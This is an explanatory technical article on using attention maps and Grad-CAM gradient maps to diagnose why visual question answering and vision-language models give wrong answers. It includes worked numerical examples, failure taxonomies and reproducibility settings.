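# Can attention and gradient maps show why a visual question answering model failed?

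## The wrong answer and its possible causes

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and returns an answer, often only a word or two. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its usual form and released about 250,000 images with some 760,000 questions.

When a visual question answering model gives a wrong answer, people often overlay a heatmap on the image to see which regions the model used and infer what went wrong. An attention map shows the weights with which the model mixes information from different image regions. A gradient map shows how sensitive the answer's score is to changes in each region's features. Whether either map can explain a wrong answer depends on which causes are being considered, so we need to identify the possible causes first.

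The VQA models of 2016 typically ran the image through one network and the question through another, then passed both results to a classifier that picked from a fixed list of common answers. Today's VQA models are usually vision-language models, which are language models that also take images. An encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into image tokens, which the language model processes along with the words of the question. In most of these models the image tokens come first, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The image tokens therefore hold the same information whatever the question is, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. The model selects the information relevant to the question later, and this step can fail even when the encoder has captured that information.

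### Questions as small programs

A compositional question takes several steps to answer, such as find, filter, relate, count and compare, whereas "Is there a dog?" takes only one. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of compositional questions to find out which steps VQA models fail at. It has 100,000 computer-rendered images and nearly a million generated questions. Each scene holds three to ten objects, which vary in shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (small or large), material (shiny metal or matte rubber) and colour (eight options). Software draws each image from a scene file that records every object's attributes and position, so the contents of the image are known exactly.

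Take a scene in this style with a red ball, a green cube behind it and a blue cube in front. Someone asks, "What colour is the cube behind the red ball?" CLEVR pairs every question with a program that computes the answer from the scene file. Here the program would be:

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_color(red, filter_shape(sphere, scene())))))))`

The program runs from the inside out. `scene` returns all three objects, and the two filters applied to its output leave only the red ball. `unique` checks that exactly one object remains. `relate` returns everything behind the ball, which is the green cube. `query_color` then returns "green", but the model answers "blue".

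In CLEVR, one object is "behind" another if it is further along the camera's viewing direction, as projected onto the ground. It does not have to be hidden by the other object or directly in line with it.

The two cubes need different colours for the example to work. In a scene given by Johnson and colleagues, both cubes are brown, so a model asked for the colour of the cube behind a cylinder could ignore the relation and still be right. Even with a green and a blue cube, a model could use a cruder shortcut, ignoring the ball and picking the cube in the back half of the scene. When Johnson and colleagues set aside the questions that this shortcut answers, their best model, which used attention, became markedly less accurate on questions about an object's attributes. They concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial words mean.

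CLEVR's original images are no longer hard for specialised models. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) list one with 99.7% accuracy, though they also caused CLEVR models to give wrong answers by rearranging the scenes. Commercial vision-language models still make errors on harder scenes of the same kind. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) rendered simple shapes on a plane and wrote true-or-false statements about five relations, choosing the statements so that the flat picture's appearance is misleading half the time. With reasoning set to low, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 got 76 to 86% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

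### Five ways to arrive at "blue"

The model may have found the right cube but misread its colour. It may have misjudged positions, placing the blue cube farther from the camera than the ball. It may have got every position right but reversed the meaning of "behind". It may have misparsed the question, reading "the cube behind the red ball" as the cube that the red ball is behind, which is the blue one. Or it may have processed the image and question correctly but still answered "blue" because most cubes in its training data were blue.

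The longest-documented cause in this field is habit, where a model gives the usual answer to a type of question instead of relying on the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" in the 2015 dataset. Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, since people mostly ask about things they can see. They then balanced the dataset by collecting pairs of similar images that give the same question different answers. The strongest model they tested, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions but 54.2% on the balanced ones.

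One of the CLEVR experiments closely resembles the running example. Johnson and colleagues trained models on scenes where every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. They then tested the models on scenes with the two palettes swapped. The attention model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, although its training scenes had included spheres in all eight colours. A model trained this way has had no examples of green cubes, so "blue" would be an unsurprising answer. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the model represented the cube as green and answered "blue" anyway, or whether the learned association between shape and colour had already distorted that representation.

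Newer models have their own biases. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models had to say whether pictures showed an animal with four legs. They were right on every original picture but averaged 25.11% accuracy on altered ones, such as a puma with five legs.

The answer "blue" is the same in all five cases, so it does not show which cause is responsible, and the model's confidence does not help much either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes examples, some of them misread colours, that three vision-language models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence. Removing the relevant part of the image barely affected the answer.

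### Three kinds of failure

The five causes fall into three kinds, and each kind has a test that would reveal it.

A perception failure occurs when the model does not correctly register an object, attribute or position needed to answer the question, such as when it misreads a colour or misjudges a position. An investigator can test for this by asking the model for the fact directly ("What colour is the cube at the back?") and by searching its internal activations for the fact. If the fact is in neither the answer nor the activations, perception probably failed.

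In a reasoning failure, the model registers the needed facts but combines them wrongly. Text replacement tests for this by giving the model a written description in place of the image and asking the same question. If the model still answers "blue", the image was not the problem, or at least not the only one. A misapplied "behind" would produce this result, and so would a misparsed question, because the question's wording has not changed. Some classifications separate misparsing from reasoning failures. *MMErroR* (2026), for example, has a category for question comprehension errors.

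If the model passes both tests, the error is a failure of use. The fact can be recovered from the model, and the model answers "green" when given the description, but it still answers "blue" when given the picture. Answering from habit is the clearest case. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. They trained small classifiers to detect whether a model's image tokens carried the right object and the right colour, material or shape. They estimate that failures of use made up 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both open models, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

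*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a wider gap on a task where models had to count the blocks of each colour in a small 3-D object. Using the image information entering the language model of Qwen3.5-27B, a trained classifier got every count right for 65.0% of objects, while Qwen3.5-27B itself did so for 3.0%. This comparison calls for some caution because the classifier was trained to count and may be doing some of the counting itself.

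All these definitions depend on what a model "registers", which is hard to establish from its answers. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill the blank in captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a photograph in which the women play soccer and the men volleyball. In cases where Gemma 3 4B guessed wrongly from the text and kept its guess after seeing the image, it scored 92.9% on questions like whether soccer was being played, and 87.5% on questions like whether the women were playing it. Fang and colleagues conclude that language habits can override evidence the model has recognised. But the same model scored only 16.1% on questions where it had to reject the false alternative, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. If a model agrees that the green cube is behind the ball and also agrees that the blue one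 is, its first "yes" is poor evidence that it registered where the green cube was.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) define their error types by tests of this sort and warn against reading the labels as the true causes. The same warning applies to the three kinds here.

### Is a wrong spatial relation perception or reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether recognising spatial relations is perception or reasoning. Johnson and colleagues list it among perceptual abilities in their introduction, then test it under the heading "Spatial Reasoning". Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, classify spatial relations as perception, but note that earlier work had called them reasoning and admit that a strict division simplifies a continuum. *MMErroR* counts a misread spatial relation as a perception error, while *SpatiaLab*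 (2026) tests relative position and depth as spatial reasoning. Researchers also classify counting differently. Johnson and colleagues treat it as a higher-level skill, while *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) treats it as a source of perceptual errors.

A more radical objection is that perception and reasoning should not be separate stages. *Position* (2025) argues that when a model leaves its reasoning to the language stage, it has already lost spatial detail that words capture badly. On that view, a wrong answer of "behind" may be a reasoning failure caused by perception ending too early.

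Much of the dispute goes away if "spatial relation" is split into the objects' positions and the rule applied to them. A model that places the blue cube farther away than the ball has made a perception error. If it has the positions right but still picks the nearer cube, it has misapplied the rule, which is a reasoning error. Dan's experiment shows that the split can be made in practice. Given ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, the three commercial models answered 99 to 100% of the items correctly, so they can apply the rules. Most of the difficulty was in working out the layout from the picture. When the models drew the scene from above, they mostly kept the order of depth but compressed the distances. The relation "between" was a partial exception. Errors on it persisted even when the models received exact pixel measurements and depths, partly because they interpreted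 the word more loosely than the benchmark's definition.

A model could answer correctly when the description says "The green cube is behind the red ball" but fail when it gives only the objects' coordinates, because the model then has to work out the spatial relation itself.

The choice of definition can also reverse a study's main finding. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the written reasoning behind wrong answers to visual mathematics problems. It traced 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to perception. Veikherman and colleagues examined the internals of two other models and attributed most errors to failures to use visual information the model had encoded. The two studies used different tasks, but they also defined "perception" differently. If a model's written reasoning calls a green cube blue, a checker that reads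 it will record a perception error, even if the image tokens encoded green.

The cause of a wrong answer matters because it determines the repair. Sharper images or a better encoder can fix a perception failure, but they don't help a model that reverses the meaning of "behind". Training in reasoning can help with that kind of error but not with a perception failure. Wu and colleagues show a case in which a model rechecks the image at length and repeats the same misreading. They put a stage of perception training before the reasoning stages, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 50.9% to 56.1%, though the later stages presumably contributed to the gain.

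The block-counting study is a clearer case. Training only the language model of Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples, with the vision encoder unchanged, raised exact counts from 3.0% to 68.6%. Blaming the encoder and replacing it would therefore have been a mistake.

### What a heatmap would have to add

Suppose someone makes a heatmap for the wrong answer and it lights up the blue cube. The useful question is whether this raises the probability of one cause over another, and by how much. For two causes A and B, Bayes' rule gives the answer:

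P(A | map) / P(B | map) = P(A) / P(B) × P(map | A) / P(map | B)

The last fraction is the evidence from the map. If the same map is equally likely under both causes, the fraction is 1, and even a vivid map gives no evidence about which one produced the wrong answer.

How much the map helps can depend on which causes are being compared, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the map highlights the blue cube in 80% of cases where the model misjudged positions, 70% where it misapplied "behind", and 10% where it misread the green cube's colour. If misjudged positions and misread colour start out equally likely, seeing the blue cube highlighted raises the probability of misjudged positions from 50% to 89%. If the alternative is a misapplied "behind", the probability rises only to 53%, so the map is almost no help in telling a perception error from a reasoning error.

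Estimating these probabilities would require a set of wrong answers whose causes are already known, and some assurance that the map is faithful, meaning that the regions it highlights are the ones the answer depended on. The prior odds, P(A) / P(B), are also hard to estimate because studies disagree about which kind of failure is more common.

Veikherman and colleagues tested whether attention could be used to detect if their two models had located the object in question and if they had registered its colour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attention scored 1.00 and 0.96 for the object, but only 0.81 to 0.83 for the colour. Their own method, which uses the content of the image tokens, scored 0.97 and 0.94 for colour. This suggests that a map highlighting the green cube may show that the model found it without showing whether it registered green.

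Both kinds of map also need access to the model's internals. An attention map uses weights from inside the network, and a gradient map requires running a calculation backwards through it. Users of closed commercial models can't see those weights or run that calculation. Dan could question Claude, GPT and Gemini about the scenes, but had to use two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to examine internal states. With a closed model, an outsider trying to explain the answer "blue" has to change the image or the question and see whether the answer changes.

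## Making an attention map

An attention map is a picture of the weights in a weighted average. The model divides the image into regions and represents each region i by a vector v_i, a list of numbers that encodes what the region contains. It computes a score s_i for each region, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The model then mixes the region vectors in those proportions and passes the result on:

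output = Σ_i p_i v_i

The map colours each region according to p_i.

The scene with the red ball and the two cubes can be reduced to four regions. If the green cube scores 2, the blue cube 1, and the ball and a bare wall 0 each, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 12.11, gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The map would be bright over the green cube, dim over the blue one and nearly dark elsewhere.

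The map doesn't show v_i, so it can highlight the green cube whether that region's vector encodes "green" or "blue". A region with a large weight may also contribute little to the output. Suppose each vector were a single number, 0.1 for the green cube and 5 for the wall. The cube would add 0.61 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06 to the output and the wall would add 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, even though the wall is dark on the map.

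### The two maps of a stacked attention network

Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, built a VQA model that takes two of these averages in a row. The attention model that Johnson and colleagues tested on CLEVR was of this type. An image of 448 × 448 pixels becomes a 14 × 14 grid, so there are 196 regions of 32 × 32 pixels each. The score of a region depends on its own vector and on a query vector u:

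s_i = w · tanh(W_I v_i + W_Q u + b)

Training sets the values of w, W_I, W_Q and b. In the first round, the query u is the question vector v_Q. The model then adds the first round's weighted average to u and uses the sum as the query for a second round. For the question "What are sitting in the basket on a bicycle?", the first map covers the bicycle, the basket and the dogs in it, and the second concentrates on the dogs.

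It is tempting to display only the second map, because it is sharper. But the model answers from the final query, which still contains the result of the first round:

u_final = v_Q + Σ_i (p_i⁽¹⁾ + p_i⁽²⁾) v_i

A region that is bright only in the first map therefore contributes directly to the answer, just as a region that is bright only in the second does. The second round also improves accuracy less than the difference in sharpness might suggest. On Yang and colleagues' split of the VQA dataset, it raised the accuracy of their best version from 56.9% to 57.6%, and a third round brought no further gain.

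### Which token

A vision-language model is a transformer, a network that repeats this averaging in every layer. Each layer also runs several averages side by side, called heads. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so every token has 1,024 maps. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, give the weight that token i places on token j in one head as

α_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j / √D)

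Here q_i is the query the head computes from token i, k_j is the key it computes from token j, and D is the length of each vector. The softmax runs over all word and image tokens up to and including i, so the weights on the image tokens sum to less than 1.

The natural choice of i for investigating the answer "blue" is the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of the answer from that position. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) uses this position. The token "blue" itself is one step too late, because the model computes attention for it only after choosing the word, to predict what follows.

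Maps for the words of the question can also mislead. In "What colour is the cube behind the red ball?", "cube" comes before "behind the red ball", and the model can't use information from later tokens when it processes a word, so the map for "cube" can't depend on which cube the question means. If both cubes are equally bright in that map, this isn't evidence that the model confused them.

A map from the end of an answer can't show what led to its first word, but it can still be useful for other purposes, such as cropping the image. In *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) used attention maps to cut away the background and then asked the question again. On V\*, a benchmark of small targets in cluttered scenes, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 38.7% to 57.1% with maps from the first tokens of the answer and to 66.5% with maps from the last. On TextVQA,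 which asks about text in photographs, the two choices differed by only 0.3 points.

### Which layers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, followed attention through the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and other models. The early layers gave most of their weight to the text. In the examples shown, the first layer spread its image attention almost evenly, and layers 6 to 11 gave the image little weight, in no clear pattern. Layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small areas that matched the evidence region, the part of the image that the correct answer depends on. Someone who displayed only layer 8 might therefore conclude that the model had ignored the picture, even though a map of layer 20 from the same run would show a bright spot.

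Entropy puts a number on how spread out a map is:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The four-region example has an entropy of 1.05, compared with 1.39 if all four weights were equal. Ge and colleagues found that average entropy fell steadily with depth, but attention stayed dispersed even in the deep layers for images full of colours and textures.

Liu and colleagues chose their layers with a test that needs only about 100 annotated examples. They took TextVQA questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence, and labelled each image patch 1 if it overlapped a box and 0 otherwise. For every layer they computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch has more weight than a randomly chosen other patch. They averaged each layer's AUROC over the examples and kept the top tenth of the layers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B these were layers 14, 15, 17 and 19, with an average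 AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for all 32 layers.

The choice of layers made a large difference on some models. Across four datasets, maps from the first half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's layers scored 0.594, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Maps from the second half scored 0.795, and maps from the selected layers scored 0.852 after some cleaning.

Other researchers have chosen different layers. Zhang and colleagues used layer 14 for LLaVA-1.5, whereas Ge and colleagues got their best results from layers 20 to 25 of the 7B version. In *R3Sieve*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 200 separate questions to choose layer 18 or 20, depending on the model, and found that the best layer varied between datasets. If there are no annotated examples, averaging all the layers may be good enough for cropping. When Zhang and colleagues zoomed in on the region a map highlighted, LLaVA-1.5 scored 55.17%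 on TextVQA with the selected layer and 55.45% with the average of all layers.

Selecting layers this way complicates diagnosis because it favours layers whose maps agree with human boxes, so some of the later agreement between map and box comes from the selection itself. TextVQA questions also tend to depend on one piece of text, while the question about the cube involves at least two objects. For CLEVR scenes, an investigator could repeat the test without human annotators by taking object positions from the scene file and labelling both the ball and the green cube as evidence.

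### Heads, averages and rollout

Most of these studies average the heads within a layer, which produces a single map but can hide that different heads attend to different objects. If one head puts 0.8 of its weight on the ball and another puts 0.8 on the green cube, the average is about 0.4 on each, just as if both heads had split their attention evenly. The separate maps are worth keeping when a question relates two objects.

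Deep layers pose a further problem. By then each token's vector already contains information from other tokens, so weight on the green cube's token may bring in information that originated elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout as a way to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer adds the output of attention to whatever a token's vector already held. Rollout represents this by mixing the layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which stands for a token keeping its own content, and then multiplying the layers together:

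A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R_l = A_l R_(l−1), starting from R_1 = A_1

Suppose that the last token puts 0.8 of its weight on patch A in layer 2, and that patch A puts 0.6 of its weight on patch B and 0.4 on itself in layer 1. The raw layer-2 map assigns all 0.8 to A. Rollout first halves the 0.8 to 0.4, then splits this between A, which gets 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and B, which gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the words by how much blanking each one changed the prediction, and compared this ranking with the attention weights. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage was much smaller on a larger model that classified sentence sentiment, where the correlation with a gradient-based ranking was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13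 for rollout.

In those models, every token could draw on every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that when tokens can draw only on earlier ones, as in most vision-language models, rollout will favour tokens near the start unless the calculation corrects for it. In *AtMan* (2023), rollout on one such model produced large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the same restriction. For today's vision-language models, averaging a few tested layers seems safer than rollout.

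Rollout also tracks only the attention weights, not the content they carry, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention passes information along, not an exact account of how the model's internal vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout isn't specific to a particular answer. Raw attention has the same limitation, since the weights at the last prompt token are the same whether someone wants to know why the model said "blue" or why it did not say "green".

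### From patches back to pixels

LLaVA-1.5 makes this step easy. It resizes the image to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid, so each of the 576 image tokens corresponds to a square 14 pixels wide. InstructBLIP, an older model, compresses its patches into a fixed set of tokens that have no place in the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply two sets of weights:

weight of patch j = Σ_t (weight of token t for the answer) × (weight of patch j for token t)

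InternVL3.5 cuts large images into as many as 36 tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. The green cube then has tokens in the thumbnail and in at least one tile, and anyone drawing the map has to decide how to combine them.

Even with a simple grid, a bright square shows only that the token at that position received weight. The information in that token may have come from other parts of the image, because the image encoder has already mixed the patches. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that transformers use some tokens to store information about the whole image.

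A grid of squares looks crude over a photograph, so most people enlarge and blur it. Yang and colleagues used a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. Liu and colleagues did the same, then darkened the low-attention parts of the image and gave it back to the model. Without smoothing, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 73.4% to 68.3%. This result supports smoothing to prepare an image for the model, but it doesn't make the blurred map a more accurate record of the original weights. If the blue cube is close to the ball, blurring can spread its brightness onto the ball.

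The colour scale can also mislead. Plotting software usually stretches each map to fill the whole range of colours, so a layer that gives the image 1% of its attention can look as intense as one that gives it 40%. Cao and colleagues caution that each of their maps has its own scale, so readers can compare where the maps are bright but not how bright they are.

### Tokens that draw weight whatever the question

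Raw maps often have bright spots in places that have nothing to do with the question. Kang and colleagues found that these spots stay in the same positions whether the map is for "knife", "cup" or another word. They call the spots visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models, where full stops and the start-of-text marker receive large attention weights.

Sinks can be recognised by extreme values in a few fixed entries of the token's vector. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are entries 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues divide each of these entries by the root mean square of the whole vector and count the token as a sink if either result has an absolute value of at least 20. Removing the sinks barely affected the models' performance, which is possible because a token with a large weight p_i can still contribute little through v_i.

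A sink changes how the whole map looks. If we add a patch of empty floor with a score of 4 to the earlier example, the patch gets a weight of 0.82 and the green cube's weight drops from 0.61 to 0.11, even though the cubes' scores have not changed.

One remedy is to run the same image with a generic prompt and remove whatever appears in both maps. Zhang and colleagues divide one map by the other, patch by patch:

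A_rel = A(question) / A(generic)

Their generic prompt is "Write a general description of the image." Division has a weakness where the generic weight is close to zero, since a tiny change there produces a huge ratio. Ge and colleagues add a constant to prevent this:

Â = A(question) / (A(generic) + λ), with λ = 0.05

The alternative is to subtract the generic map and set negative values to zero. The table shows all three corrections applied to the invented example, assuming the floor scores 4 under the generic prompt and everything else scores 0. The last three columns use unrounded weights.

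| Region | Question | Generic | Ratio | Ratio with λ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.819 | 0.932 | 0.88 | 0.83 | −0.113 |
| Green cube | 0.111 | 0.017 | 6.49 | 1.65 | 0.094 |
| Blue cube | 0.041 | 0.017 | 2.39 | 0.61 | 0.024 |
| Red ball | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.88 | 0.22 | −0.002 |
| Wall | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.88 | 0.22 | −0.002 |

All three maps make the green cube the brightest region, but they differ elsewhere. With λ, the empty floor ranks above the blue cube. The constant λ has a larger effect when the weights are smaller. Across several hundred image tokens, the average weight is below 0.01, so a λ of 0.05 would exceed most values in the generic map unless the investigator rescaled the maps first.

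Ge and colleagues compared division with subtraction on TextVQA. Cropping with divided maps improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 9.33% relative to its starting point, while cropping with subtracted maps improved it by 4.53%. Cropping with the uncorrected question map improved it by 4.80%, so subtraction was no better than no correction. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the divided map had almost no advantage over the uncorrected one.

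In November 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed a correction called subspace projection. The methods above usually average the generic prompt's maps into one, which loses information if different words of the prompt produce different patterns. Suppose one word of "Describe the image." highlights the floor and another highlights the wall. A question map that highlights only the floor would not match the average of those two maps well. Subspace projection removes any part of the question's maps that some weighted combination of the generic maps can reproduce.

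The method starts with a table H that has one row for each word token of the question and one column for each image token. Each entry is the square root of a weight, after division by the total weight that the word gives the image. A second table, H₀, holds the same values for the generic prompt. From H₀ the method derives B₀, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span all combinations of its rows. Then

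R = H − (H B₀ᵀ) B₀

d_j = Σ_t R_tj²

The matrix R is what remains of the question's maps, and d_j is the brightness of image token j in the corrected map. At every crop size Cao and colleagues tried with Qwen3-VL-4B on V\*, crops based on this map covered the targets better and led to more correct answers than crops based on raw, divided or subtracted maps. Leaving the projection out of their full system lowered accuracy only from 95.3% to 93.7%, a difference of three questions out of 191.

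The squaring in the last step can mislead someone diagnosing a wrong answer. Entries of R can be negative where a word gave a patch less weight than the generic pattern predicts, and squaring makes those patches bright too. Every generic-prompt correction also removes attention that an object would attract under any prompt. In a scene with only a ball and two cubes, "Describe the image." probably draws attention to all three, so the correction may dim the objects the question is about. Displaying the raw and corrected maps side by side is safer.

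### What to record

Others can reproduce a map only if they know all of these choices. Liu and colleagues document most of theirs, and their settings for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are a useful template.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model and number format | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, bfloat16 |
| Prompt | Full wording, including permission to say that the image lacks the evidence |
| Token | The position that predicts the first answer token |
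| Layers | 18, 22 and 24 of 28, chosen on 100 TextVQA examples |
| Heads | Averaged |
| Outliers | Any patch over 10 times its brightest neighbour takes the average of its neighbours |
| Smoothing | Gaussian, strength 0.5 relative to the image's shorter side |

A full record would also give the image size, the patch grid, whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1, the colour scale, and the share of attention that went to the image as a whole. If the map includes a generic-prompt correction, the record would also give the exact prompt, the formula and any constant.

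The record should also name the model that produced the map, since it is not always the model that gave the answer. Standard software discards attention weights to save memory, and keeping them requires a slower setting called "eager". LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 ran out of memory with this setting on an 80 GB graphics card, so Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make the maps for those models. Maps from another model can help a model answer better, but they are not evidence of what happened inside the model that answered.

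Saving the raw weights for every layer and head, before any averaging or smoothing, lets other people redo the later steps with different choices.

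## Making a gradient map

A gradient map, unlike an attention map, is specific to one answer. It is computed from that answer's score, so "blue" and "green" each have their own map.

A gradient is a rate of change. If raising one feature of one image region by 0.01 would raise the score for "blue" by 0.02, the gradient of that score with respect to that feature is 2. If the score would fall by 0.02 instead, the gradient is −2, and if the score would stay the same, the gradient is 0. Networks learn using gradients, so training software can also compute the gradients for all the features in a single pass backwards from the score.

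### Grad-CAM

The best-known gradient map comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It was made for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because its channels tend to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and still preserve position.

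The first step is to choose an answer c and take its score y_c, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The next is to compute the gradient of y_c at every position (i, j) of every channel A_k. Averaging these gradients over the Z positions of a channel gives the channel's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c / ∂A_k,ij

Grad-CAM then multiplies each channel by its weight and adds up the results:

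S = Σ_k α_k A_k

Finally, it replaces every negative value in S with 0, an operation called ReLU.

Suppose the network divides the running example into a 2 × 2 grid, with the red ball at top left, the green cube at top right, bare floor at bottom left and the blue cube at bottom right. There are two channels:

A_1 = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]

A_2 = [[0, 3], [0, 0]]

For the answer "blue", let the weights be 0.5 and −0.2. Then

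S = 0.5 A_1 − 0.2 A_2 = [[1, −0.6], [0, 0.5]]

map = [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]]

The finished map is brightest on the ball, half as bright on the blue cube and dark everywhere else.

### The region that counted against the answer

The green cube and the floor both have a value of 0 on the finished map. The floor activated neither channel. The green cube strongly activated a channel that lowers the score for "blue", and its contribution of −0.6 appears on the map as 0. Someone who saw only the finished map might conclude that the model had overlooked the green cube, when it was the only region that counted against the wrong answer.

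Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values from the maps because these probably belong to other objects in the image. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in photographs, the error rate was 59.65% with negative values removed and 74.98% with them kept. This is a good reason to remove negative values when locating an object, but diagnosing a failure often requires them.

The simplest remedy is to display S itself, with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a second map, made by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, this map would be [[0, 0.6], [0, 0]], which highlights only the green cube. Removing the contents of a highlighted region should make the model more confident in the chosen answer.

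Averaging the gradients can also mislead. An average of −0.2 could come from gradients of −0.2 in all four regions, or from −0.8 on the floor and 0 everywhere else. In the second case, a small change to the green cube's features would not change the score for "blue", yet Grad-CAM would still assign the green cube −0.6.

### Which answer to explain

Someone investigating a wrong answer can make a map for the answer the model gave, for the correct answer, or for the difference between their scores. The choice can change which part of the image the map highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model what colour the fire hydrant in a picture was. The map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

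In the running example, suppose the channel weights for "green" are 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows S before negative values are removed.

| Region | "Blue" | "Green" | "Blue" minus "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Green cube | −0.6 | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| Floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cube | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ball and the blue cube are the brightest regions on the map for "blue", but they support "green" just as much. Only the green cube distinguishes between the two answers, and it favours "green". Applying Grad-CAM's last step to the difference would produce a blank map.

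In the simplest networks, an answer's score is a weighted sum of the channels' averages plus a constant, and the values of S add up to exactly the score minus that constant. Here they add up to 0.9 for "blue" and 2.4 for "green". Since the model answered "blue", the constant for "blue" must be more than 1.5 higher than the one for "green", perhaps because "blue" was the more common answer in training. Most VQA models do a more complicated calculation after the last convolutional layer, so the sums are only a rough guide.

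The subtraction has to come before the removal of negative values, because subtracting one finished map from the other would give the green cube −0.9 instead of −1.5.

The difference often best matches what the investigator wants to know. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) draws on research showing that people explain why one event happened rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) applies this idea to Grad-CAM by using gradients that contrast two classes.

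A map for the correct answer can highlight the right object even when the model gives that answer almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that an image classifier was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, was about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. So a map for "green" that highlights the green cube is no evidence that the model came close to answering "green". The scores of both answers should accompany the maps.

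Using probabilities instead of scores also changes the result. If "blue" and "green" are the only plausible answers, and p is the probability of "blue", then

gradient of log p = (1 − p) × (gradient of y_blue − gradient of y_green)

So the gradient map for the log-probability of "blue" is the difference map multiplied by 1 − p. If the model is 99% confident in its wrong answer, the values are a hundredth of their original size.

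In a vision-language model, the natural target is the score of the token "blue" at the position where the model predicts it. The score of "green" at the same position can serve as a comparison. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, some of the image's influence on the answer may pass through that text.

### FiLM, a network without attention

Some VQA models have no attention weights to display. One is FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) built for compositional questions. It scored 97.7% on CLEVR, compared with 76.6% for a stacked attention network.

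FiLM turns the image into 128 channels, each a 14 × 14 grid. A separate network processes the question and produces two numbers for each channel c, a multiplier γ_c and a shift β_c:

new F_c = γ_c F_c + β_c

The same two numbers apply at all 196 positions, so the question can give one region more weight than another only indirectly, by scaling channels whose values already differ between regions. For example, if a channel has the value 2 at the green cube and 0 elsewhere, a multiplier of 3 raises the value at the green cube to 6 and leaves the rest at 0. A multiplier of 0 switches the channel off everywhere.

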